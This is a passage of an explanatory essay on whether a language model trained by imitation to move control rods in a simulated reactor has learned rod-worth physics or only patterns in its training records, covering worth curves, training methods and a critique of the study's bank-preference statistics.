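# Do learned controllers acquire implicit physical knowledge? How to interpret which actuators they prefer, and why

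## Background: control rods, redundant actuators and how controllers are trained

A controller reads the state of a machine and issues commands to move it towards a goal. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, using equations that describe the machine. A learned controller is a neural network that learns its behaviour from data. Its policy is the function it computes, which takes a state and a goal and returns commands. The commands go to actuators, the devices that can change the machine, such as motors, valves, magnetic coils or the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

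Many machines have more actuators than a given job needs. An electric car, for example, can slow down with its friction brakes or by running its motor as a generator. A learned controller with such a choice often uses one actuator nearly every time. This preference could mean that the controller has learned some physics, namely which actuator works best, or it could come from how somebody assembled the training records. Both can produce the same behavior, so the question of which is responsible arises for a small language model that Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained to move two groups of control rods in a simulated reactor (*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*).

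### Several commands, one result

Actuators are redundant when different combinations of them produce the same result. In the two-group reactor, a command consists of six numbers (a position, a time and a speed for each group), while the goal is a single number, the final power. If F maps a command a to its result and o is the desired result, the commands that work form the set {a : F(a) = o}. This set is large because the command has many more numbers than the goal. The operator can move either group alone, both at once, or one after the other.

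When several commands would reach the goal, a policy that issues only one needs some other basis for choosing, a tie-break. In a hand-built system the tie-break is usually written down. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer replica of a research reactor at Purdue University that exchanges data with the real one. Several rod movements can bring that reactor to much the same final state, so the software treats the target as a constraint and ranks the remaining options by an objective function, which might be to use less fuel or to limit the build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons. Anyone who wants to know why the software recommends one movement over another can look up the objective. A learned policy also has a tie-break, but it is somewhere in the network's weights rather than written down.

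### Reactivity and rod worth

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the one before. At k = 1, the reaction holds steady. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures the distance from k = 1. Negative reactivity makes the power fall, and positive reactivity makes it rise. In a power reactor, the fall normally stops at a new level because the fuel and water cool, which restores some reactivity.

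Control rods contain materials that absorb neutrons, such as boron, cadmium or hafnium. Inserting a rod reduces reactivity, and withdrawing it increases reactivity. Large reactors have many rods, which operators move in groups called banks. The worth of a rod or bank is the change in reactivity it causes. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* distinguishes integral worth, which is the total up to a given position, from differential worth, which is the change per unit of movement at that position, or the slope of the integral worth.

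That slope varies greatly with the position of the rod tip. Moving the tip near the top or bottom of the core, where there are few neutrons, changes reactivity little, while the same movement near the middle changes it a lot. The handbook describes the integral worth curve as S-shaped and the differential worth curve as bell-shaped.

*Fundamentals of Nuclear Reactor Physics* (2008) derives an exact form of the curves for an idealised core. It assumes a uniform cylindrical core with nothing around it to reflect neutrons back, and a rod too weak to disturb the neutron flux (roughly, how many neutrons pass through a small region each second). The reactivity that the rod removes is then proportional to the square of the flux, summed over the volume the rod occupies. The flux counts once because it determines how many neutrons the rod absorbs. It counts again because a neutron absorbed near the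 middle, where the flux is high, would probably have gone on to cause another fission, whereas one absorbed near the edge might well have leaked out anyway.

Along a core of height H the flux follows a cosine, cos(πz/H), where z is the distance from the mid-height. It peaks in the middle and vanishes at both ends. A rod that enters from the top to a depth x covers the stretch from z = H/2 − x to z = H/2. Integrating cos²(πz/H) over that stretch, and dividing by the same integral over the whole height, gives the share of the rod's total worth that is in play. With u = x/H for the inserted fraction:

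integral worth = total worth × (u − sin(2πu)/2π)

Differentiating with respect to u gives the slope:

differential worth = total worth × (1 − cos(2πu))

The bracket in the second formula is 0 when the rod is fully out, rises to 2 at the halfway point and returns to 0 when the rod is fully in. So a step in the middle of the core is worth twice the average step, and a step at either end is worth almost nothing. The rod in the handbook's practice exercise follows much the same curve. It has 16 inches of travel and a total worth of 260 pcm (a pcm is a hundred-thousandth of a unit of reactivity), and the middle four inches account for 120 pcm, or 46%. The formula gives 47.5% for the same quarter of the travel.

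### Two banks, ten steps

In the reactor that Lee and colleagues simulated, each bank travels 180 steps and is fully withdrawn at step 180. Every run starts with bank 1 at 180, entirely out of the core, and bank 2 at 100. Bank 2 therefore has 80 of its 180 steps inserted, so its u is 0.444.

Suppose somebody inserts bank 2 by ten steps, from 100 to 90, to reduce power modestly. Its inserted fraction rises from 0.444 to 0.5 and its integral worth from 39.0% to 50.0% of the total, so the ten steps insert 11% of the bank's worth. The same ten steps on bank 1 raise its inserted fraction from 0 to 0.056 and insert about 0.1% of its worth, roughly a hundredth as much. If the two banks have equal total worth, bank 1 has to travel about 48 steps to match ten steps of bank 2. Five steps of bank 2 and about 38 of bank 1 also produce the same reactivity change, if one simply adds the two contributions.

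The advantage depends heavily on the size of the move. The table shows the share of each bank's total worth that the formula gives for each insertion.

| Steps inserted | Bank 2, starting at 100 | Bank 1, starting at 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 48.9% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 61.0% | 61.0% |

The banks tie at 100 steps because the curve is symmetric, so bank 2's path from 44% inserted to fully inserted mirrors bank 1's path from fully out to 56% inserted. At that point bank 2 can go no further, and only bank 1 can lower the power more. Bank 2 is therefore more effective for small and medium cuts from this starting position, but not for very large ones. If the banks' starting positions were swapped, bank 1 would be the better choice.

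A second asymmetry, unrelated to the slope of any curve, is that a fully withdrawn bank can lower the power but cannot raise it, because it cannot be withdrawn any further. Raising the power from this starting position therefore requires withdrawing bank 2, so a controller that always used bank 2 for these increases would not be showing a preference.

A real core departs from the formula, sometimes by a lot. The derivation assumes a single weak rod, but a whole bank is strong enough to push the flux away from itself. The size of this effect depends on the core's height in migration lengths, a measure of how far a neutron travels before it is absorbed. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Reactor Physics* shows that a bank follows something close to the ideal curve in a core 10 migration lengths tall, while in a core 50 tall the curve is badly skewed and the bank has little effect until it is more than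 halfway in. Many power reactors are more than 50 migration lengths tall. For the 50-length core, with a bank that removes 2% of the multiplication when fully inserted, the textbook's equation gives bank 2's ten steps between 6 and 7% of its total instead of 11%. Bank 1's ten steps remain near 0.1%, so the ranking does not change.

Measurements on a smaller scale also show that a rod's worth depends on its position. Theos and colleagues measured the worth of an auxiliary rod in the Purdue reactor by moving it in small increments and recording how the neutron count changed, while an operator compensated to keep the reactor steady. They fitted the results with two sine terms, a dominant one for the overall shape and a smaller one for the deviations. The 11% and the 48 steps are best read as an illustration of how strongly position matters, not as properties of the simulator that Lee and colleagues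 used.

### Three ways to train a controller

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve a score, and the policy can reflect only those facts about the reactor that affect the score, directly or indirectly. The three common training methods differ in what the score measures.

In imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, the training data are records of what an expert did in various states. The network proposes a command for each recorded state, and training adjusts the weights to bring the proposal closer to the recorded command. The network's own commands don't have to be executed, so their consequences play no part in training. Reactor engineers use imitation mainly for speed, because model-predictive control, a standard method, takes a lot of computing to solve an optimisation problem at every time step. *Structured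 Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains a network to copy such a controller for a reactor that has to follow changes in electricity demand, and *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) has the same aim. The network also copies how the expert breaks ties between commands. If the expert's cost function favours one bank, a faithful copy favours that bank too, whether or not anything inside the copy corresponds to the cost function.

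Redundancy also makes imitation harder because the average of two correct answers can be wrong. Suppose half the records for a given power reduction show bank 2 moving ten steps and the other half show bank 1 moving 48. A network that minimises squared error will learn to output the average, five steps of bank 2 and 24 of bank 1. By the formula, this delivers about 7% of a bank's worth, but the reduction needs 11%. Language models avoid the problem because they output probabilities over possible next symbols, so they can keep both answers as separate options. Something must then pick between the options each time the model runs.

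In reinforcement learning, the controller tries a command, usually in a simulator, and a reward function written by the designer scores the outcome. Training then adjusts the weights so that commands with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to control drums, rotating cylinders that do the job of rods in some very small reactors. *ISNPS Tech Report 105*, from the University of New Mexico, describes a network that withdraws control rods during simulated start-ups and gets their positions to within 1.6% of the target values. In reinforcement learning, a controller can come to prefer one actuator because using it earned more reward. With two banks, a reward that penalised rod travel would push the policy towards bank 2 for small cuts because of the worth curve.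 A reward based only on final power would favour neither bank where both hit the target equally well, so small differences in how often each one misses, or luck early in training, could decide the choice.

Goal-conditioned imitation sits between these two. It uses records of commands and their results. During training, the network receives each result as if it had been the goal, and its weights are adjusted to make it more likely to output the command that produced that result. For example, in one record bank 2 went in by ten steps and the power fell to some level P. The network receives "reach P" as its input, and the recorded movement is the correct answer. If bank 1 went in by 48 steps in another record and the power also fell to P, that movement is an equally correct answer. No command in the data counts as a failure, because each is paired with the result it produced. Lee and colleagues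 trained their model this way, without any reward.

So training gives the network no signal that one bank is better than the other, though it does provide plenty of information about the reactor. In the training records, ten steps of bank 2 produce the same power as 48 steps of bank 1. A network that hits its targets reliably must have learned in some form how steps of each bank correspond to power, at least over the range of powers in its training data. This leaves open whether the network has knowledge of rod worth and, separately, whether such knowledge affects which bank it picks. A network could accurately work out how far to move bank 2 and still pick bank 2 for no physical reason.

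### Learned reactor control in 2026

Most of this work takes place in simulators. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) lists autonomous control, design optimisation and safety diagnostics as the main areas of nuclear research on reinforcement learning. Commercial plants use AI for more modest tasks. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes an assistant, announced to the US fleet in August 2026, that helps staff navigate the plants' enormous document collections.

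PUR-1, the research reactor at Purdue, is the notable exception to the simulator rule. It is a low-power reactor with three control rods, and was the first in the United States licensed to run on fully digital instrumentation and control. In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois had adjusted its power remotely and automatically, in real time. The control system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia. The team began with a conventional automatic loop and then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone on site moving a rod by hand, and the reactor's own safety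 systems could override it throughout. Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gave figures for how closely the power held to its target.

The demonstration shows that a learned model can take part in running a physical reactor, under tight limits. Theos and colleagues explain that the digital twin's commands never go to the reactor's own control system. They go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig has a single auxiliary rod, which is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on a motorised arm. Because the model had only one rod to move, the demonstration reveals little about which actuators a learned controller prefers.

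## Actuator preference: what the reactor study measured and claimed

Lee and colleagues trained a language model that can choose which rods to move. It moved bank 2 alone in 76.1% of 2,000 simulated runs and bank 1 alone in 20%. They interpret this as evidence that the model learned some reactor physics from its data, namely that the partly inserted bank is the effective one to move. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the 76.1% measures a preference.

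### What counts as a preference

A controller prefers actuator A to actuator B if it uses A more often than B in situations where either would reach the goal. A plain count of how often it uses A would also include situations where only A would work, and using A there doesn't show a preference. In the study, for example, every power increase from the starting position requires bank 2.

The count splits neatly into these parts. Let f be the share of all runs in which the controller uses A, n the share in which only A would work, and c the share in which either would. Suppose the controller uses A whenever it has to, and let p be the share of the open cases that go to A. Then

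f = n + c × p, and so p = (f − n) / c

The preference is p. The frequency f equals p only when every case is an open one.

Efficiency and precision are properties of the actuator, not of the controller. An actuator is efficient if each step has a large effect, and precise if a one-step error changes the result only slightly. The two tend to conflict. In an idealised core with two equal banks, moving bank 2 by 10 steps reduces reactivity as much as moving bank 1 by 48, so bank 2 is far more efficient. But if each bank stops one step short, the error is about 1.1% of a bank's worth with bank 2 and only 0.6% with bank 1, because bank 1 ends its move where each step changes reactivity less. A controller could prefer a bank because it is efficient, because it is precise, or for neither reason.

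### The experiment

Lee and colleagues started from SmolLM2-360M, a general-purpose language model small enough to train on one desktop graphics card. The model takes and produces only text, so they wrote each reactor record as a string of eight numbers: the starting power (always 1.0), the final power, and the six numbers of the rod command.

The records came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. KOMODO takes the whole command at the start, computes how the reactor responds, and returns the final power. The controller therefore cannot correct its command during a run.

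The reactor study built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records and trained a separate model on each. It fixed the mix of action types in advance. In 30% of the records only bank 1 moves, in 30% only bank 2 moves, in 30% both start moving together, and in 10% both move but start at different times.

Training had two phases. In the first, the network trained on the six command numbers without the powers and learned what a valid command looks like. In the second, it received the powers and learned to produce the command from them. This phase used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The first phase was essential, because a model that skipped it hit 0.3% of its targets.

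Each model was tested on 2,000 new targets. A run counted as a success if the final power came within 5% of the target, and runs that came within 1% were also counted separately.

| | Training records | Model trained on 1,000 | Model trained on 10,000 | Model trained on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 alone | 30% | 78.1% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Bank 1 alone | 30% | 16.6% | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| Both banks | 40% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
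| Within 5% of target | – | 36.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Within 1% of target | – | 6.0% | 26.2% | 92.0% |

The table shows two patterns: the model tends to move one bank rather than two, and it favors one bank over the other. The paper reports in its abstract that the model concentrates 95% of its runs on "a single-bank strategy". This figure measures only the first pattern, because it adds the runs with bank 1 alone to the runs with bank 2 alone. That pattern is strong, since two-bank moves make up 40% of the records and about 4% of the largest model's runs. But the paper uses rod worth as an argument about which bank to move, so the relevant comparison is 76.1% against 20%.

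The abstract of an earlier version of *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Lee, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) also claimed that the model rejected about 70% of its training distribution. That figure is the share of records in which something other than bank 2 alone moved, but the model did not reject all of those, because it used bank 1 alone in a fifth of its runs. Lee and colleagues later dropped this claim but kept the 95% figure when they reworded the abstract again.

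### The case for learned physics

The argument starts from the data, in which bank 1 alone and bank 2 alone each account for 30% of the records. A model that merely reproduced this mix would use them equally often, but the model studied used bank 2 nearly four times as often as bank 1. An engineer would also pick bank 2 for most moves from that starting position, because it begins near the steep part of its worth curve.

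The model's accuracy also suggests that it has learned something about the reactor. It landed within 1% of the target in 92% of runs, with no chance to correct itself. A hand-built controller that multiplied the requested power change by one fixed number came within 5% in only 40.7% of runs, and a version with six separately tuned numbers did so in 75.8%. According to the paper, neither hand-built controller represents the best of conventional reactor control.

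Lee and colleagues also compare the model's commands with records held out from its training. In the 3,009 records where only bank 1 had moved, the largest model's position for bank 1 was off by 27 steps on average. The model still almost always hit its targets in the simulator, though errors of that size ought to ruin the result. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reason about what commands do instead of memorising them.

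A simpler account fits the same numbers. If the record used bank 1 and the model made an equally good movement of bank 2 instead, the model's position for bank 1 would be far off, but the power would still be right. Something like this must have happened in at least some of those records, because bank 2 stood still in all of them and yet the model's position for it was off by 5 steps on average. This is the closest thing in the study to direct evidence of a preference, because moving bank 1 would certainly have worked here. But the study reports only the average error, and an average of 5 steps could come from many small movements of bank 2 or a few large ones.

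Their last argument compares the model with human operators. In full-scale plants, they write, operators first move the most effective bank, usually the one on the steepest part of its curve, and move several banks together only when necessary. On this account, the model rediscovered a rule that people had taken decades to work out. The parallel is more interesting because a computer generated every training record, so the model cannot have copied the habit from operators' logs.

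Still, the habit of using bank 2 could also have come from the starting positions. The study chose them to resemble normal plant practice, in which one bank stays out of the core and another sits part of the way in for fine adjustments. With the banks in those positions, any tendency to use bank 2 will look like good operating practice, whatever caused it. The paper also cites no source for what operators do. Its hand-built controllers move bank 2 first and use bank 1 only when bank 2 runs out of travel, because they were programmed to.

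The paper also calls the preference a reusable piece of structure and notes that the same training recipe worked with a second simulator, PyRK. But a PyRK command consists of an amount of reactivity and a duration, with no banks to choose between, so success there provides no evidence about actuator preference.

### Preference before competence

Lee and colleagues propose a mechanism for the preference. They argue that as the training set grows, the network estimates more accurately how likely each type of action is to succeed, and shifts towards the types that succeed most often.

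The preference does not strengthen as the models improve, although it should if this is true. The model with 1,000 records used bank 2 alone in 78% of its runs, slightly more than the model with a hundred times the data, and it missed most of its targets. It missed by more than 10% in 771 runs, 576 of which used bank 2 alone. Those 576 were 37% of all its runs with bank 2 alone. The paper reports that none of the model's four action types succeeded even half the time. So the preference was fully present before the model had any reliable strategy.

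One could reply that a thousand records might be enough for a network to learn that bank 2 is the strong bank, but far too few for it to learn how far to move that bank. This explanation differs from the study's, because it attributes the preference to the bank's strength rather than its record of success.

A more basic problem is that, in both phases, the network was trained to predict the numbers in the records. The simulator ran the network's own commands only after training, to score them, and the scores were never used to update the weights. The paper sometimes implies otherwise, for example when it describes the success criterion as a learning signal that rewards good choices, but the network cannot have learned from a criterion that was applied only after training. The records could not have supplied such a signal either, because none of them counts as a failure and the network therefore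 has no way to estimate a success rate from them.

The two-bank moves offer a small check on the idea that the model picks whatever is most reliable. The largest model moved both banks together in 75 runs and succeeded in only 23 of them. The authors describe these moves as a specialised tool for the rare cases in which a single bank would not be enough. Their other figures point the other way. The model hit every target that called for a change of more than 10%, so all of its 53 misses came on small changes, and 52 of the misses were moves of both banks together. In roughly 50 of the 75 cases, then, the model used its least reliable type of action for a small adjustment that bank 2 could easily have made alone. (Elsewhere in the paper the authors give success rates of 99.5% for bank 2 alone and 97% for bank 1 alone, which would imply about 20 more misses than they counted.)

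Lee and colleagues also set out a formal test to tell optimisation from memorisation. It uses two quantities. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its runs over the four action types, from 0 if it always uses the same one to ln 4, or 1.386, if it uses all four equally. Divergence, in full the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mix of actions at runtime departs from the mix in the training data:

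divergence = Σ P(runtime) × ln [P(runtime) / P(training)]

The sum runs over the four action types and is zero when the two mixes are identical. In the test as first stated, more data should move a model that memorises closer to the training mix and a model that optimises further from it.

They first reported the second pattern, with divergence rising from 0.18 to 0.22 to 0.31 across the three models and entropy falling from 1.38 to 1.21 to 0.89. Those entropies were impossible, because a model that uses bank 2 alone in 78% of its runs cannot have an entropy above 0.77, however the remaining runs are divided. They later recomputed both quantities from the run counts and released the script.

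| | Model trained on 1,000 | Model trained on 10,000 | Model trained on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, first reported | 1.38 | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| Entropy, recomputed | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Divergence, first reported | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Divergence, recomputed | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The trends are gone from the new numbers. Divergence dips and then returns to where it began, which does not support optimisation under the original test. The criterion changed along with the numbers, so that a memorising model should now have a divergence near zero and an optimising model a divergence well above zero. All three models meet the new criterion for optimising. But one of them fails in almost two thirds of its runs, so a high divergence can hardly be a sign of optimisation for success. It does rule out a model that reproduces the overall mix of its data regardless of the target. However,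 plenty of ordinary imitators would also depart from that mix, because of the data and because of how a program picks one answer from the network's probabilities.

The paper no longer labels the three stages "memorisation", "early policy" and "mature agency", because three data points cannot settle the mechanism. It still uses "optimization" throughout.

### Power increases

Some of the 76.1% certainly reflects necessity, although everything above treats it as a preference. Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn and can only lower the power, so every increase requires bank 2. The test included increases, since one of the hand-built controllers was tuned separately for increases and decreases, and the paper reports its results for each. But the paper breaks down the language model's results only by the size of the change, and it doesn't say how many targets were increases.

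The value of p depends heavily on the share of targets that were increases. If half were increases and the model handled all of them with bank 2 alone, they would account for 50 of the 76.1 percentage points. The other 26.1 would come from decreases, so p, the share of decreases handled with bank 2 alone, would be 0.261/0.5, or 52%. Bank 1 alone would have handled 40% of the decreases. A split of 52 to 40 is a mild preference and needs much less explanation than 76 to 20. If only 30% of the targets were increases, p would be 66%.

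Some very large decreases may also have left the language model no real choice, because bank 2 has only 100 steps left to insert and may not be able to deliver them alone. The better of the two hand-built controllers hit just 16.9% of the large decreases, which the study attributes to deep insertion using up the rods' remaining worth. Excluding any targets that bank 2 could not reach alone makes the preference for bank 2 look stronger. If half the targets are increases and another tenth are beyond bank 2's reach, p is 0.261/0.4, or 65%.

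So the published totals are compatible with a strong preference or with hardly any. Settling the question would take little work, since the study's code is public. Anyone with the simulator could search for the best command for each bank alone on each of the 2,000 targets, keep the targets that both banks can hit, and count how often the model used each bank on those targets.

### Swapping the starting positions

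Lee and colleagues saw a related weakness. Every run began with the banks in the same positions, so the model might favor bank 2 regardless of its position. They tested this by swapping the positions, and the result is the best evidence in the paper.

They trained a new model on 100,000 records. Half began from the usual start and half from a mirrored one, with bank 1 at step 100 and bank 2 at step 180. They added the two starting positions to the text the network reads, so that one network could respond to both. Then they ran it 2,000 times from each start, drawing targets from the same distribution as before.

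| | Usual start (bank 2 partly in) | Mirrored start (bank 1 partly in) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 alone | 18.4% | 41.4% |
| Bank 2 alone | 79.6% | 47.1% |
| Both together | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| One after the other | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Within 5% of target | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| Within 1% of target | 67.3% | 58.4% |

Use of bank 1 more than doubled, and use of bank 2 fell by 32.5 percentage points. Both changes occurred within one network, which could distinguish the two situations only by their starting positions. The study concludes that the model follows a context-dependent rule of using whichever bank sits on the steeper part of its curve. A fixed habit of using bank 2 would not easily produce such a large change, if the model were free to use either bank for every target.

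But a model that followed the rule would have used bank 1 for most of the mirrored runs. This one still used bank 2 more often, even though bank 2 was now fully withdrawn. Bank 1 should have been able to hit most of the targets alone. From the usual start, bank 2 alone hit at least 79% of them. In the mirrored start, bank 1 begins at the step where bank 2 began before, and the paper describes bank 1 as the stronger of the two, so it should reach at least as many. Yet the model used bank 1 alone in only 41% of the mirrored runs. In well over a third of them, it did not use bank 1 alone even though that bank was in the steep region and could have hit the target.

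The paper's explanation is that the banks are not true mirror images. In the simulated core, bank 1 has six rod assemblies and bank 2 has four, so a step of bank 1 changes the power more. This makes fine control harder when bank 1 is in the steep region, and the paper suggests that the model compensates by using bank 1 less and moving both banks together more often.

The asymmetry is real, but it fits poorly with the rule it is meant to defend. If the model prefers the bank with the most effect per step, it should use bank 1 more when bank 1 is stronger. The idealised worth formula, with worth taken as proportional to the number of assemblies, gives the first ten steps of bank 2 about 65 times the effect of bank 1's from the usual start. From the mirrored start, it gives bank 1's first ten steps about 147 times the effect of bank 2's. Bank 1's advantage in the second case is more than twice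 bank 2's in the first, yet the model chose the more effective bank about half as often.

The paper switches its explanation from efficiency to precision. It attributes the preference at the usual start to the large effect of each step of bank 2, and the preference at the mirrored start to the drawbacks of a large effect. Precision on its own would also count against bank 2 at the usual start, where it is again the more sensitive bank for a modest cut. A trade-off between precision and travel might explain both preferences. For the cut that ten steps of bank 2 would make, the formula gives bank 2 about 1.5 times the other bank's sensitivity from the usual start and 2.7 times from the mirrored one, so a controller that weighed the two could reasonably prefer bank 2 in the first case and the other bank in the second. However, the paper does not propose such a trade-off, and nothing in the training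 rewarded short travel or penalised sensitivity.

Power increases offer a more mundane explanation for the whole shift. Swapping the starting positions also swaps which bank can raise the power. Every increase needs bank 2 from the usual start and bank 1 from the mirrored start, so the model would use bank 1 more after the swap even if it handled decreases identically from both starts. The next table gives the share of decreases that bank 2 alone must have handled, for different shares of increases among the targets. It assumes that bank 2 alone made all the increases from the usual start and none from the mirrored start.

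| Targets that were increases | Decreases by bank 2 alone, usual start | Decreases by bank 2 alone, mirrored start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 47% |
| 20% | 75% | 59% |
| 32.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 59% | 94% |

If a little under a third of the targets were increases, the model used bank 2 for 70% of decreases whatever the starting positions, and the apparent rule about steep curves is just a fixed preference plus necessity. If half were increases, the model used bank 2 for more of the decreases when that bank was fully withdrawn, which is the opposite of the rule. Its use of bank 2 shifts in the claimed direction only if the share of increases was smaller than in either case, and even with no increases, bank 2 handled 47% of the decreases when fully withdrawn.

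These percentages are slightly uncertain because the model missed the 5% band in 9.7% of the mirrored runs, and some of those misses may have been futile attempts to raise the power with bank 2. If all of them were, the break-even point moves from 32.5% to about 42%. The test also gives a rough upper limit on the number of increases. At least 37% of the mirrored runs succeeded using only the withdrawn bank, so their targets must have been decreases, or increases so small that leaving the power alone would have been close enough. At most about 63% of the targets were therefore larger increases. An even split between increases and decreases, the obvious guess for a test with changes in both directions, is well within that limit.

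When Lee and colleagues generated the records for the mirrored start, they also mirrored the sampling logic, so the bank in the steep region kept the same role in the data. If the way they sampled commands had favoured bank 2 in the original records, for example by giving it more regular or predictable movements, it would have favoured bank 1 in the mirrored ones. A network that had learned only the patterns in its records would then also have shifted towards bank 1 when the positions changed.

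## Statistical regularity: how imitation alone can produce a preference

When Lee and colleagues swapped the starting positions, they also mirrored their sampling of commands, so the model's shift towards bank 1 could have come from the records alone. A pattern of this kind is a statistical regularity, meaning that it predicts the recorded action whether or not it reflects how the system works. Some regularities come from physics, such as deeper cuts in power going with deeper insertion. Others, such as three commands in ten beginning with the number 180, come from how researchers choose the mix of actions and the layout of a record. Imitation training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, since any pattern that helps to predict the recorded command improves the score.

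The fixed 30/30/30/10 mix in the reactor study's records does not rule out such explanations. The mix at a particular goal can be very different from the overall mix, and the program that picks one command from the network's probabilities can change the mix again.

### Balanced overall, unbalanced at each goal

A controller receives one goal at a time. A goal-conditioned imitator that has learned its data perfectly will therefore reproduce the mix of actions among the records that share that goal. Bayes' rule gives this mix:

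P(actuator | goal) = P(actuator) × p(goal | actuator) / p(goal)

Here P(actuator) is the actuator's share of all records. The term p(goal | actuator) is the density of its outcomes at the goal, or how thickly its records cluster around that result. The denominator is the density for all records together. It is the same for every actuator, so it drops out of the comparison:

P(actuator | goal) ∝ P(actuator) × p(goal | actuator)

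Balancing a dataset makes P(actuator) equal for all actuators but leaves the densities as they were.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of records for a strong actuator and a weak one. The strong actuator's outcomes are spread evenly over power changes from −50% to +50%, so each percentage point holds 1% of its records. The weak actuator's outcomes are spread evenly from −10% to +10%, so each point holds 5%. Near a 5% change, weak records outnumber strong ones by five to one, so a perfect imitator uses the weak actuator with probability 5/6. At a 30% change there are no weak records, so the imitator always uses the strong actuator.

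Training never compared the two actuators on precision or any other measure, so the imitator would behave the same way if the weak one were slow or expensive to run, as long as the records were the same. To an engineer, though, this behavior would look like a physical rule of using the weak, precise actuator for fine adjustments and saving the powerful one for large moves.

How often the imitator uses each actuator overall depends on the goals the tester picks. If the goals follow the same distribution as the recorded outcomes, the imitator uses each actuator half the time, as in the training data. If the goals are spread evenly from −50% to +50%, only a fifth of them are within the weak actuator's range, and the imitator uses the strong actuator in 83% of runs. The divergence from the training mix is then 0.24, without any optimisation.

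The reactor test seems to have used evenly spread goals. The success rates Lee and colleagues report for each size of change imply that about 19% of the 2,000 targets were changes below 10%, about 39% were between 10 and 30%, and about 42% were larger. An even spread up to 50% would give 20%, 40% and 40%. A faithful imitator is certain to reproduce the 30/30/30/10 mix on these targets only if the outcomes in its training records were spread the same way. Outcomes are not usually spread that way when the records are made by choosing rod commands first and then simulating the resulting power.

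### Steep responses spread the records thin

The density of outcomes depends partly on physics. Suppose researchers draw an actuator's commands x with density q(x), and the outcome F(x) rises or falls steadily as x increases. The commands in a small interval dx produce outcomes in an interval of width |F′(x)| dx. The same records now cover that width, so

p(goal | actuator) = q(x) / |F′(x)|, at the x for which F(x) = goal

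The density of an actuator's records at a given outcome is inversely proportional to the slope of its response there, because a steeper response spreads the records over a wider range of outcomes.

For control rods, the slope is the differential worth. The table assumes two equal banks that follow the idealised worth curve, with each bank's final position in the records drawn uniformly from its 180 steps. It gives the probability that a perfect imitator uses bank 2 rather than bank 1 for various cuts, counting only records in which a single bank moves.

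| Size of cut, as a share of one bank's total worth | Bank 2 from the usual start (partly in) | Bank 2 from the mirrored start (fully out) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 11% | 36% | 64% |
| 30.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |

This imitator makes its small cuts mostly with the withdrawn bank, because that bank's first steps have almost no effect and so fill the records with small changes. The rule inferred in the reactor study is the opposite, to use the bank on the steep part of its curve. If the sampling was roughly even, outcome density cannot explain why the reactor model preferred bank 2 for modest cuts, and a purely statistical explanation would need some other factor.

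### Choosing one command from many probabilities

A decoding rule uses a language model's probabilities to pick one symbol. The simplest rule draws each symbol with the probability that the model assigns to it. Many programs first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature (T). They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours symbols that were already likely. As T approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely symbol approaches 1. Always picking that symbol is called greedy decoding.

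In the example of the strong and weak actuators, the odds at a 5% change are five to one for the weak actuator. With the same network, the odds become 25 to one at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding never uses the strong actuator for small changes.

Low temperature can also make an imitator better than its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games, without giving them any information about how good the players were. Each network was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

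Zhang and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this improvement must come from the decoding. A perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of its teachers' probabilities, so its average score cannot exceed the best teacher's. Sampling at low temperatures beats the best teacher if and only if always choosing the most likely move does. Choosing that move acts as a majority vote, which removes many blunders because weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on the good move. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the training data.

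The chess networks were trained only to imitate, yet they departed from their data and did better as a result, which the reactor study takes as a sign of optimisation. But a vote among chess players favours good moves because bad moves are spread across many alternatives, whereas the reactor records contain no bad commands for a vote to remove. A vote over those records favours whatever they repeat most often in the same form, which need not be the better bank.

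### The first number in the command

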